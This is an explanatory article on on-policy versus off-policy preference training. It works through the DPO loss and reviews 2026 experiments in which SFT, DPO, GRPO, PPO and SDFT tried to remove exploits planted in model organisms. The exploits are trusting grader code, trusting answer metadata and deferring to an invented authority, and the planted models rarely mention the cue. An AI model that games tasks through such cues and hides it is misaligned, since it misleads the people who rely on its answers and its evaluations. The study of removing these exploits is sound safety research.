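# Off-policy preference training and the removal of learned exploits with DPO

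## What do on-policy and off-policy mean in training a language model?

Off-policy preference training adjusts a language model using pairs of responses written by another model, a person, or an earlier version of the same model, rather than by the model in its current state. One response in each pair is labelled "better". The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), introduced in May 2023. Developers have used DPO or its variants on many well-known models, including Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3, mostly to make them more helpful. Models sometimes learn during training to get a good score without doing the task, and developers could also use DPO to try to remove that behaviour. In experiments in 2026, DPO mostly failed to do this, which raises doubt about whether a dataset fixed in advance is enough.

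### Training after pretraining

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the text so far. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) \cdot \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \cdots \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

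Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$, and $\theta$ is the set of model parameters. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains a system by trial and reward, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, the policy is this probability distribution over responses. Sampling means drawing a response from it, so the same prompt can yield different responses.

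After pretraining a model on large amounts of text, developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They supply a prompt and a target response, typically written by a person, and adjust the parameters to make each token of the target more probable. SFT uses only examples to imitate, so it has no way to use a response labelled as bad.

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a judgement, by a person or another model, of which is better. The better one is the chosen response and the other is the rejected response. A reward is a number that scores a single response. For open-ended requests, it generally comes from a reward model, a second network that developers train on preference pairs. For a mathematics problem, a program can compute the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one.

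Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts these parts into a loop, which Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, sets out step by step. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. A frozen copy of the starting model, known as the reference model, computes how probable it would have found the same text. The optimizer then makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less so, and the loop begins again with new samples. The purpose of the frozen copy is the KL penalty, a deduction from the reward for drifting away from the starting model. With the penalty included, the quantity to maximise is

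$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses that the policy itself generates. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the trained model closer to its starting point. Lambert notes that many recent set-ups for training reasoning on checkable problems turn the penalty off. DPO optimises the same penalised objective directly from preference pairs, and in its original form it needs neither a reward model nor sampling during training.

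### Where the responses come from, and when

Training is on-policy when the model learns from responses generated by its current version, and off-policy when the responses come from any other source. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the most basic division among training methods. Its off-policy category includes human demonstrations, ready-made preference pairs, the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, and replayed outputs from earlier versions of the same model.

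Unlike off-policy and on-policy, the terms offline and online describe whether the dataset is complete before training begins. Offline training uses a fixed dataset, while online training adds new responses as it goes. Xu, Li and colleagues (2024) warn in *BPO* that online does not mean on-policy. They treat on-policy training as a special case of online training in which every sample comes from the current policy.

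*RePO* (2025) describes a form of reinforcement learning that keeps the model's earlier outputs in a buffer and trains on them alongside new ones. The training is online because the dataset keeps growing, but the replayed outputs are off-policy. Offline data can also be on-policy at first. If developers sample responses from a model once and then train that same model on them, the data are on-policy for the first update and off-policy afterward, because the model has changed.

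The literature uses these terms more loosely, and their meanings vary between papers. According to the RLHF Book's *Definitions*, people working on preference tuning often extend "on-policy" to include responses from the checkpoint at which preference training starts. *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes off-policy training as training on a static dataset without further sampling, which others call offline training. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) departs furthest from the strict sense by treating a response as on-policy if the reference model gives it more than some small probability $\epsilon$, regardless of who or what wrote it. For a model with a fault, the strict sense is the safest guide because the fault can change during training, and only samples from the current model are sure to reflect that change.

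Neither distinction depends on the loss function, the formula that training minimises. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online and offline training using a close relative of DPO. Both versions had the same loss and the same set of adjustable settings, and differed only in where the responses came from. DPO also accepts pairs from any source, so although people usually run it off-policy, they don't have to.

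The source of the training responses matters because a model chooses each token based on the ones it has already written. Suppose a written solution begins "Dry air is mostly nitrogen". Training on it adjusts what the model does after that opening. If the model tends to open differently in use and then makes a mistake, the written solution may do little to correct it. According to Zhao and colleagues, off-policy data can include useful behaviour that the model would not yet produce by itself, while on-policy data cover the situations its own choices lead to.

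### One question, four sources of data

Suppose developers want a preference pair for the prompt "Which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere? (A) nitrogen, (B) oxygen, (C) argon, (D) carbon dioxide." They could get one in several ways.

Both responses can come from other models. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, two open models from 2025, did this on a large scale. The chosen responses came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. For the question about the atmosphere, the large model might explain why the answer is nitrogen and the small one might guess oxygen. The model in training might never have written either response. The data for Tülu 3, a year earlier, mixed responses from the model in training with responses from a wider pool of models.

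Another option is to sample several answers from the starting model, keep a correct one and an incorrect one, and train on them without sampling again. *OffSeeker* (2026) applies this method to agents for long research tasks. The fine-tuned model made several attempts at each task. Pairing each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst gave four pairs per task and about 21,000 overall. These pairs show the model's real successes and failures, but after a few hundred updates they reflect its earlier behavior.

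The remaining options refresh the data during training. In iterative DPO, developers train on a whole dataset, generate a new one with the resulting model, and repeat. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained with DPO at several values of $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the generating model. At $s = \infty$, the generating model never changes and the training is offline. At $s = 100$, 10 or 5, the training is what they call semi-online, and the answers to the atmosphere question come from a model slightly behind the current one. At $s = 1$, every update uses answers from the latest model, so the training is both online and on-policy.

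| Source of the responses | Timing | Relation to the current model | Methods usually found here |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or other models | Offline | Off-policy | SFT, standard DPO |
| The starting model, sampled once | Offline | On-policy at the first update, off-policy afterwards | Standard DPO on the model's own outputs |
| A recent version, resampled at intervals | Online | Slightly or moderately off-policy between refreshes | Iterative and semi-online DPO, PPO with several updates per batch |
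| The current model, sampled at every step | Online | On-policy | Online DPO, GRPO |

Two of these methods come from reinforcement learning. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind early RLHF, often makes several updates on one batch of samples, so the samples are slightly out of date by the last update. It compensates by weighting each sample by the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and by limiting how much that ratio can affect the update. Lanchantin and colleagues still class PPO as inherently on-policy, because in practice the lag is only a few updates. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) scores several sampled responses to a prompt against their average, and most open-source implementations use fresh samples for every update.

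Researchers generally agree that standard DPO belongs in the upper half of the table. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, call its data "purely offline and off-policy" and attribute this to the cost and delay of collecting human judgements. They add that the methods people call online are, strictly speaking, only partly online, since new data arrive in batches between updates.

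### Exploits and their removal

The prompt about the atmosphere could also include a tag, in what looks like the question's metadata, that wrongly gives the correct answer as C. A model that does the task will still answer A, but a model that has learned to trust such tags will answer C. On a question whose tag was right, the second model would look competent. Trusting the tag is an exploit, meaning behaviour that scores well, or follows a planted cue, without doing the intended task. Researchers also use such prompts on ordinary models. *Where does hint following and concealment arise* reports a test of four public checkpoints of OLMo-3, from successive stages of its training, with an incorrect answer in a tag inside a block of question metadata.

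Cleanup is further training meant to remove an exploit the model already has. When developers know the cue, they can easily make the training data by keeping the misleading tag in the prompt and supplying a response that reasons its way to the right answer. SFT uses that response as the target, while DPO uses it as the chosen response in a pair and also needs a rejected one.

When a model acquires an exploit by accident, nobody knows exactly what it learned or how often the behaviour appears, which makes it harder to judge whether cleanup works. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to show a known fault. *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models* (He, Jiang and colleagues) describes one made from 2,000 multiple-choice examples, four fifths of which contained a planted hint. The exploit rate was the share of questions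 that the model answers correctly without the hint but changes to the planted wrong option when the hint is present. Training raised that rate from 19.8% to 71.9% in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and from 26.1% to 70.3% in the larger GPT-OSS-20B. The starting rates show that ordinary models already follow hints sometimes, so a sensible target for cleanup is the original rate, not necessarily zero.

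A fault planted in a model organism can be so fragile that almost any further fine-tuning removes it, in which case removing it is weak evidence that the method works. Some faults also have no cue to build data around. He and colleagues trained a second organism on insecure code, after which it gave harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions. With no cue to target, they had to use general safety examples instead.

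The claim about DPO comes from 2026 experiments on model organisms, in which researchers tried five training methods for removing planted exploits. DPO left most of the exploits in place, and part of the proposed explanation was that offline DPO, being off-policy, never observes the model's actual exploit behaviour. This is literally true, since offline DPO never samples responses from the current model, but it is less clear how much it explains. If the rejected response in the atmosphere pair is "oxygen", the pair doesn't contain the exploit answer. If the rejected response is "argon", the pair contains the answer the exploiting model would give, although nobody sampled it from that model. That response would even count as on-policy by the definition in *P$^2$-DPO*. SFT did not sample from the model either, yet it removed most of the exploit in the same experiments.

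How developers should repair a model depends on why DPO fails to remove the exploit. A fixed set of pairs takes little compute to train on and is easy to reuse, whereas on-policy training requires the model to generate responses throughout, and a judge or a program to score them. If DPO fails because the fixed pairs lack responses the model now generates, developers need on-policy samples, and a larger fixed dataset of the same kind will not help. If the fault lies in DPO's loss or in the choice of rejected responses, they could collect on-policy samples and still be left with the exploit, when SFT on data they already had might have removed it.

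## What does the DPO loss measure, and which responses can it change?

For each preference pair, the DPO loss measures how much the model has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. It has no term for any other response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives this loss from the penalised reward objective, which covers every response the model might write. The derivation shows how a loss about two responses can replace an objective about all of them, and when it fails to do so.

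### From the reward objective to the loss

For a single prompt, dividing the penalised objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right]$$

Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his RLHF course, solves this by writing $r/\beta$ as $\log e^{r/\beta}$ and moving it into the fraction. The expression then compares the policy with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$, the reference model's probabilities reweighted by reward. These weights don't add up to 1, so they need dividing by their sum over all responses, $Z(x)$, known as the partition function. After that step the expression is a KL divergence minus $\log Z(x)$. The divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions match, and $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, so the best policy is

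$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right)$$

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward. One extra unit of reward multiplies this factor by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoided the problem by solving the equation for the reward instead:

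$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Apart from a constant for each prompt, the reward is the logarithm of the factor by which the response's probability has changed. Any policy therefore implies a reward function, and the loss can train the policy by fitting that function to human judgements.

The fit needs a model of how people choose. DPO uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

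$$p(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. Equal rewards give a 50% chance, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%. Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so the subtraction removes it. Putting the trainable policy in place of the optimum and maximising the likelihood of the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss:

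$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma(\beta m)\right], \qquad m = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

Computing the margin $m$ takes four log-probabilities, one for each of the two stored responses under each of the two models. Training usually starts with the policy equal to the reference model, so every margin starts at zero and the loss at $\log 2$, or about 0.69, whichever response is more probable. In a cleanup, the reference model is the exploiting model. A positive margin then means that the correct response has become more probable relative to the exploit than it was before training, but the exploit may still be more probable.

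The derivation also changes the expectation. The original objective averages over responses that the policy generates, whereas the DPO loss averages over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The two lead to the same policy if the pairs in $\mathcal{D}$ determine the reward of every response, up to a constant for each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this constant affects neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. However, the data do not determine the reward of a response that appears in no pair.

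*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses an example with three responses to show that a policy can minimize the DPO loss while giving most of its probability to a response outside the dataset. The reference model splits its probability evenly between $y_1$ and $y_2$ and gives $y_3$ none. The dataset has one pair, with $y_1$ preferred to $y_2$. The loss is as low as it can go whenever $y_2$ has probability zero, so a policy that gives 0.1 to $y_1$ and 0.9 to $y_3$ minimizes it. PPO could not produce this policy, because its KL penalty applies to whatever the policy generates and would rule out $y_3$.

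The loss permits the outcome in that example, but gradient descent won't necessarily reach it. In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses to each, however, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one response outside the dataset from 0.11 to 0.23. Lanchantin and colleagues also note that DPO has no theoretical guarantee that expected reward rises when the loss falls.

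### What one update does

Differentiating the loss gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\sigma(-\beta m)\,(g_c - g_r)\big]$$

where $g_c$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the policy's log-probability for the chosen and the rejected response. Training moves the parameters against this gradient. The first term in the inner brackets pushes the chosen response's log-probability up, and the second pushes the rejected response's down. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the step. It starts at 0.5, rises towards 1 if the margin turns negative, and shrinks as the margin grows, which is the source of margin saturation. At a margin of 6, the weight is about 0.35 if $\beta = 0.1$ and about 0.0025 if $\beta = 1$. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without the weight could make the model degenerate.

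The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' terms, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls faster. Lambert shows this in a DPO run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model, where the margin widened even though the chosen responses' log-probability drifted down. The lost probability must go to responses outside the pair, but the loss does not determine which ones.

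### How the gradient compares with SFT and reinforcement learning

SFT, DPO and policy-gradient reinforcement learning all use the same building block, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the direction in parameter space that makes response $y$ more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, treats the methods as variations on one formula that differ in where the responses come from and in the coefficient on each. For SFT the coefficient is a constant 1, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) sets out, and the update follows

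$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^\star \mid x)$$

for a target response $y^\star$ from the dataset. An on-policy policy gradient follows

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where the advantage $A$ is how much better a response scored than the model's average for that prompt. Subtracting the average reduces noise and, as Lambert shows, leaves the expected gradient unchanged. DPO has the same form with two responses whose coefficients are equal in size and opposite in sign, which is how *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) adds it to a common framework.

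| Method | Responses in the gradient | Coefficient | Source of the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | The target | 1 | Dataset |
| Offline DPO | The chosen and the rejected response | $+\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ and $-\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$ | Dataset |
| On-policy policy gradient | Each sampled response | Its advantage, positive or negative | Current model |

If a model exploits on 90% of its attempts, about 90% of the responses used to compute an on-policy gradient are exploits. SFT on correct answers trains on no exploits. Offline DPO uses exploits only as rejected responses, and only those the developers supplied.

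### What "never observes" could mean

The claim that offline DPO never observes the exploit has at least three possible meanings, and they differ in how much they explain.

In the most literal sense, "off-policy" means that the training loop draws no samples from the current model, which is true of both SFT and offline DPO. The current model still affects each DPO update, because training recomputes the probability it assigns to the two stored responses. In the original DPO recipe, Rafailov and colleagues sample both responses from the reference model once, before training, and then ask people to label them. Developers who used this recipe to remove exploits would be sampling from the model that had learned them, so the exploits would probably end up in the data.

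The dataset may instead lack the exploit, depending on how the developers made the pairs. If the model answers with a single letter, a rejected response consisting of that letter matches the exploit exactly. If the model usually writes a sentence first, a rejected response from a template may reach the same wrong answer in words that the model almost never uses. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, expect that when another model or a person wrote the pair, both responses generally have low probability under the model being trained. Responses sampled from that model tend to have higher probability.

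The claim could also mean that the gradient does not lower the exploit's probability. This is the reading that matters for cleanup, and whether it is true depends on the loss and the model as well as the data. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes an attempt to teach a small Brazilian Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests, using DPO on pairs the model had generated. Accuracy on the training pairs was close to perfect, yet the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. The paper's explanation is that the margin measures a decision between two specific texts, while behaviour in use depends on how the model starts its own response. The dataset was small, so the result shows only that this kind of failure is possible with self-generated pairs.

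DPO on a model's own samples can make its behaviour worse. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, sampled two responses per unsafe prompt from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, labelled refusals as preferred over other responses, and trained on the pairs with DPO. The refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For over 70% of the prompts both responses were refusals, so DPO was mostly lowering the probability of one refusal in favour of another. When the researchers kept only the 5% of pairs whose two responses the model represented most differently, training raised the refusal rate. The model had produced the responses in both cases, so the drop came from how the paired responses differed, not from where they came from.

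### An example with three responses

A made-up example shows how the dataset can contain the exploit while the gradient leaves most of it alone. Suppose the model has only three possible responses to the question about the atmosphere with the misleading tag. It gives probability 0.90 to the exploit in its own wording ("C"), 0.09 to the exploit as worded in the dataset ("The answer is argon"), and 0.01 to the correct answer. Each response has one adjustable score, or logit, which training can change without affecting the others. The softmax function turns the scores $s$ into probabilities:

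$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{N}, \qquad N = \sum_j e^{s_j}$$

The DPO pair uses the correct answer as the chosen response and the dataset's version of the exploit as the rejected response. Suppose training raises the correct answer's score by 3 and lowers the rejected response's score by 3. The three values of $e^{s}$ are then in the proportions 0.90, $0.09 \times e^{-3} \approx 0.0045$ and $0.01 \times e^{3} \approx 0.20$. Dividing each by their sum, about 1.105, gives the new probabilities.

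| | Exploit, model's wording | Exploit, dataset's wording | Correct answer | Total exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before cleanup | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 99% |
| After DPO | 0.81 | 0.004 | 0.18 | 82% |
| After SFT | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 40% |

As intended, DPO has made the correct response about 45 times as likely as the rejected one, up from one-ninth as likely, but the model still exploits about 82% of the time.

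The reason is that DPO's loss uses a difference of log-probabilities. The log-probability of a response is $s_i - \log N$, and both responses contain the same $\log N$, so

$$\log \pi_c - \log \pi_r = s_c - s_r$$

The score of the exploit in the model's own wording affects the other two probabilities only through $N$. Once $N$ has gone, the loss does not depend on that score, and its gradient with respect to it is exactly zero. ($N$ is a different quantity from the $Z(x)$ in the derivation, although subtraction removes both.)

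The exploit in the model's own wording gains probability at first. When the scores of the correct and rejected responses have moved by 1 each, its probability is 0.94, because the rejected response has lost more probability than the correct one has gained. It later loses probability, but only because the correct answer takes up more of the total. If training continued until each score had moved by 4.5, the exploit rate would fall to about 50%. DPO could therefore remove the exploit in this example by raising the correct answer's score far enough, although the weight on each update shrinks as that score rises.

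SFT on the correct answer minimises $-\log \pi_c = -s_c + \log N$, where the normalising term does not cancel as it does in DPO. The gradient with respect to each score is the response's current probability, minus 1 for the target. In the first step the correct answer's score rises in proportion to 0.99, and the two exploits' scores fall in proportion to 0.90 and 0.09. SFT therefore lowers the score of the most probable wrong response the most, without sampling that response or needing an example of it in the data. The table shows the result of many small SFT steps, stopped when the correct answer's score has risen by 3, as in the DPO case.

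With a reward of 1 for the correct answer, 0 for either exploit and no KL penalty, the expected on-policy policy gradient update in this example is exactly the SFT update multiplied by the probability of a correct answer. Sampling therefore adds no information about which responses to make less likely. The probability of a correct answer is 0.01 at the start, so the expected update is initially a hundred times smaller than the SFT update, and a batch of samples may contain no correct answer. The comparison favours SFT because someone has already supplied the correct answer, whereas reinforcement learning needs only a way to score responses.

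The original objective would have treated the two exploits alike, because both should get the same low reward. With the reward difference that DPO learned in the example, the objective's optimal policy assigns probability 0.18 to the model's wording, 0.02 to the dataset's wording and 0.80 to the correct answer, so it exploits about 20% of the time. This policy and the one that exploits 82% of the time both have a margin of 6, so they have the same DPO loss, and monitoring the loss cannot distinguish them.

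### Where real models differ from the example

A real model computes a token's score as the inner product of a vector for that token and a hidden vector that represents the text so far, so responses do not have separate scores. A DPO update also changes the hidden vector, which changes the score of every token. Razin and colleagues proved that, when the chosen and rejected responses are single tokens, every other token's log-probability rises or falls according to how well its vector aligns with the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, apart from a shift common to all these other tokens.

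Sharing parameters can help remove an exploit. If two wordings of the exploit have similar representations, lowering the probability of the dataset's wording also lowers the probability of the model's own. But sharing parameters can also lower the probability of the preferred response. When Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" on a single prompt, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose. The vectors for "No" and "Never" have much in common, so subtracting one from the other removes most of what makes either a negative answer. For longer responses, the researchers found it difficult to say in general which ones would become more likely.

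The cancellation is also exact only where the two responses share a prefix, meaning the prompt and all the text before the current token. Real responses have many tokens, and each token has its own normalising term, which depends on everything before it. The formulas that Ren and Sutherland give for the effect on individual scores imply different behaviour in different parts of a pair:

- Where both responses begin with the same tokens, the two halves of the gradient cancel completely and DPO has no effect on those tokens.
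- At the first token that differs, the example applies. The chosen token's score rises, the rejected token's score falls, and the loss puts no direct pressure on any other token.
- After that point the two prefixes differ and nothing cancels. Along the chosen response, DPO acts like SFT with a smaller coefficient and pushes down the alternatives to each token. Along the rejected response it does the reverse, and raises the alternatives in proportion to their current probability.

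The first differing token matters most if the model's exploit begins differently from both responses. Suppose the chosen response starts with "Dry", the rejected one with "The", and the exploit with "C". The loss puts no direct pressure on "C", and its changes later in the pair affect text the model will seldom reach. If the rejected response also starts with "C", the pair pushes directly against the exploit.

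When training pushes down a token that is already unlikely, most of the freed probability goes to whichever token was most likely before. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They proved it for a simple classifier and observed the same pattern in language models, where long runs of off-policy DPO made almost every response they tracked less likely, including the chosen ones. When DPO is used to remove a learned exploit, the most likely continuation may well be the exploit itself, so the squeezing effect could make it more likely. The effect is much weaker when the model assigns the rejected response a reasonable probability, so *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) proposes weakening the push only once a rejected response has become very unlikely.

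The example does not apply if the rejected text is the exploit in the model's own wording. With "C" as the rejected response and the same changes of 3, the probabilities become 0.13 for the model's wording, 0.27 for the dataset's and 0.60 for the correct answer. The exploit rate is then about 40%, as low as with SFT. Most of that is the dataset's wording, which has tripled in probability because nothing in the pair pushed it down.

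## What happened when five methods were used to remove a planted exploit?

In the 2026 experiments behind the claim about DPO, researchers planted an exploit in each model and tested five training methods for removing it. Only SFT removed most of the exploit every time. DPO removed almost none of it in eight of nine conditions. After trying to remove the exploit, the researchers trained each model further to see whether it would return. They published the experiments online as a technical report and describe the work as ongoing.

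### Planting the exploits

The researchers built their model organisms with MMLU, a widely used test of four-option multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. They added a cue to each question and used SFT to train the model to give the answer the cue pointed to. Each organism learned one of three exploits: trusting a snippet of Python that looked like part of the program grading the test, trusting an answer in XML metadata, or deferring to the opinion of an invented authority, which the researchers call sycophancy. They planted each exploit in Qwen3-4B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which makes nine conditions.

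The researchers give no formula for the exploit rate, but it appears to be the share of cued questions that the model answers with the planted wrong answer. After three passes through the training data, the rate was 100% in both small models and between 98.5% and 100% in GPT-OSS-20B. The trained models mentioned the cue in at most 0.4% of their responses, so a reader would have had little sign of what was wrong.

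The small models had mostly ignored the cues before this training. Qwen3-4B started at 19.3% for grader code and 13.3% for metadata, and Llama-3.2-3B at 25.0% and 21.0%. GPT-OSS-20B, by contrast, already exploited grader code 91.5% of the time, metadata 88.5% and the authority's opinion 98.0%, so planting the exploit added between 2 and 10.5 percentage points. Cleanup of that model therefore mostly tested whether the methods could remove behavior it already had before the exploit was planted.

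Those starting rates are surprisingly high. A later paper from the same group, *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), measured 26.1% for the same untouched model. It used harder questions and a different measure, so the two rates need not agree, but a gap this large still makes it hard to know what the 20B results measure.

For cleanup, the researchers kept the cues and replaced the planted answers with the correct ones. Planting and cleanup both drew on a pool of 2,000 questions from MMLU's test split. The validation split supplied 500 questions for the later training and another 1,031 for evaluation. The three sets did not overlap. The researchers also used 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, to check whether the results held on a different dataset.

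This design keeps the test questions out of the training data, but it gives the cleanup an unusual advantage because the cleanup data contained the same cues, in the same kind of question, as the test. The researchers acknowledge that this may favour SFT in particular, because SFT directly trains the model to give the correct answer on inputs that trigger the exploit.

### How much of the exploit each method removed

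The five methods were SFT, DPO, GRPO, PPO and SDFT. SDFT usually stands for self-distillation fine-tuning, in which a version of the model acts as its own teacher. The table gives suppression, which is the fall in exploit rate in percentage points. Each cell lists the results for grader code, metadata and the authority's opinion, in that order.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-OSS-20B | Reported mean |
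|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 62.5 / 73.6 / 70.6 | 93.3 / 87.8 / 94.4 | 89.0 / 87.5 / 90.0 | 83 |
| GRPO | 0 / 0 / 0 | 53.1 / 57.2 / 0 | 0 / 0.5 / 0 | 13, with PPO |
| PPO | 0 / 0 / 0 | 49.7 / 75.4 / 0 | 1.5 / 0.5 / 0 | 13, with GRPO |
| SDFT | 8.2 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 70.4 / 22.5 / 11.4 | No result | 16 |
| DPO | 0 / 3.7 / 0 | 2.5 / 0.6 / 0 | 1.0 / 68.0 / 2.0 | 9 |

SFT's results range from 63 to about 95 points, and its worst result is better than any other method's mean. In GPT-OSS-20B, it reduced the exploit rate for grader code to 9.5%, compared with 91.5% in the original model. SFT did more than undo the planting here, because it taught the model to ignore a cue that the original model usually followed.

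GRPO and PPO tended either to fail completely or to work well, so their averages describe almost no individual run. Results depended heavily on the random seed, which fixes chance elements of training such as which responses the model samples. With grader code in Llama-3.2-3B, GRPO suppressed the exploit by 82.2 and 77.0 points with two seeds and not at all with another. PPO suppressed the metadata exploit in the same model by 98.2, 95.6 and 32.4 points. Neither method had any effect on the authority exploit in either small model, with three seeds each. The researchers attribute the failures to zero-variance collapse, in which every sampled response gets the same reward, so the rewards provide no training signal.

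They also tried sampling at higher temperatures, which makes unlikely responses more common. No setting helped with grader code. For metadata, eight samples per question at a temperature of 1.5 gave 100% suppression with GRPO and 96.6% with PPO, but doubling the number of samples brought suppression back to zero. The researchers suggest that the extra samples diluted the signal. The difference might also be chance, since changing only the seed could move GRPO from 0 to more than 80 points.

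DPO's results for the two small models lie between 0 and 3.7 points. They vary so little across runs, three per condition on Qwen3-4B and two on Llama-3.2-3B, that more seeds would probably not change the conclusion. The evidence for GPT-OSS-20B is weaker because the researchers report neither the number of runs nor their spread, which suggests one run per condition. The single large success, a fall from 99.0% to 31.0% on the metadata exploit, is too big to be explained by the choice of test questions, but nobody knows whether a second run would repeat it. In the same model, DPO reduced the grader-code exploit by only 1 point. The researchers suggest that scale may matter but do not otherwise explain the difference.

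The small number of runs is less of a concern for SFT, because it succeeded in all nine conditions and the later paper repeated the result. With three seeds per model, He and colleagues found that SFT lowered the exploit rate from just over 70% to 5.9% in GPT-OSS-20B and 3.9% in Qwen3-4B. They did not include DPO in the comparison, so the technical report is still the only evidence that DPO failed.

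### Could DPO have failed because of its settings?

To check whether DPO was simply badly tuned, the researchers repeated the cleanup with four values of $\beta$ (0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0) and with 2, 5 or 10 passes through the data. They did this for grader code in both small models and for metadata in Llama-3.2-3B, a total of 36 runs. Suppression was 0% in 35 runs and 0.6% in the other, which was on metadata with the lowest $\beta$ and the longest training.

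A better $\beta$ or more training probably would not have made DPO succeed on the small models, since these runs covered a 100-fold range of $\beta$ and a fivefold range of training passes. The researchers conclude that the failure is structural, meaning that it comes from the method and not from its tuning. The sweep does not establish this, because they do not report varying the learning rate or the preference pairs. A very low learning rate could leave behaviour unchanged at every $\beta$, although the models did learn something, since the DPO loss fell during training.

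The sweep also left out GPT-OSS-20B, the only model on which DPO had worked. Including it could have shown whether DPO's success on the metadata exploit depended on a particular setting, and whether another setting would have removed the other two exploits.

The most serious gap is that the researchers do not say how they built the preference pairs. The chosen response was presumably the correct answer to a cued question, as in the SFT data. The rejected response could have been the planted answer, another wrong answer, or text sampled from the organism. They also do not say whether the responses were single letters or included reasoning.

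DPO's preference pairs may or may not have contained the exploit as the organism would have written it. If they did, DPO failed even though its data included the behaviour it was meant to remove. The later paper documents its cues and cleanup data in detail, but it did not test DPO, so it had no pairs to describe.

The reported DPO loss for GPT-OSS-20B fell steadily from 1.59 to −7.70 while the exploit remained. The standard DPO loss cannot be negative, because it is the negative logarithm of a number between 0 and 1. The starting value is also odd, because the loss normally begins at about 0.69. It could start at 1.59 if the reference model were a different model, such as the one from before the exploit was planted.

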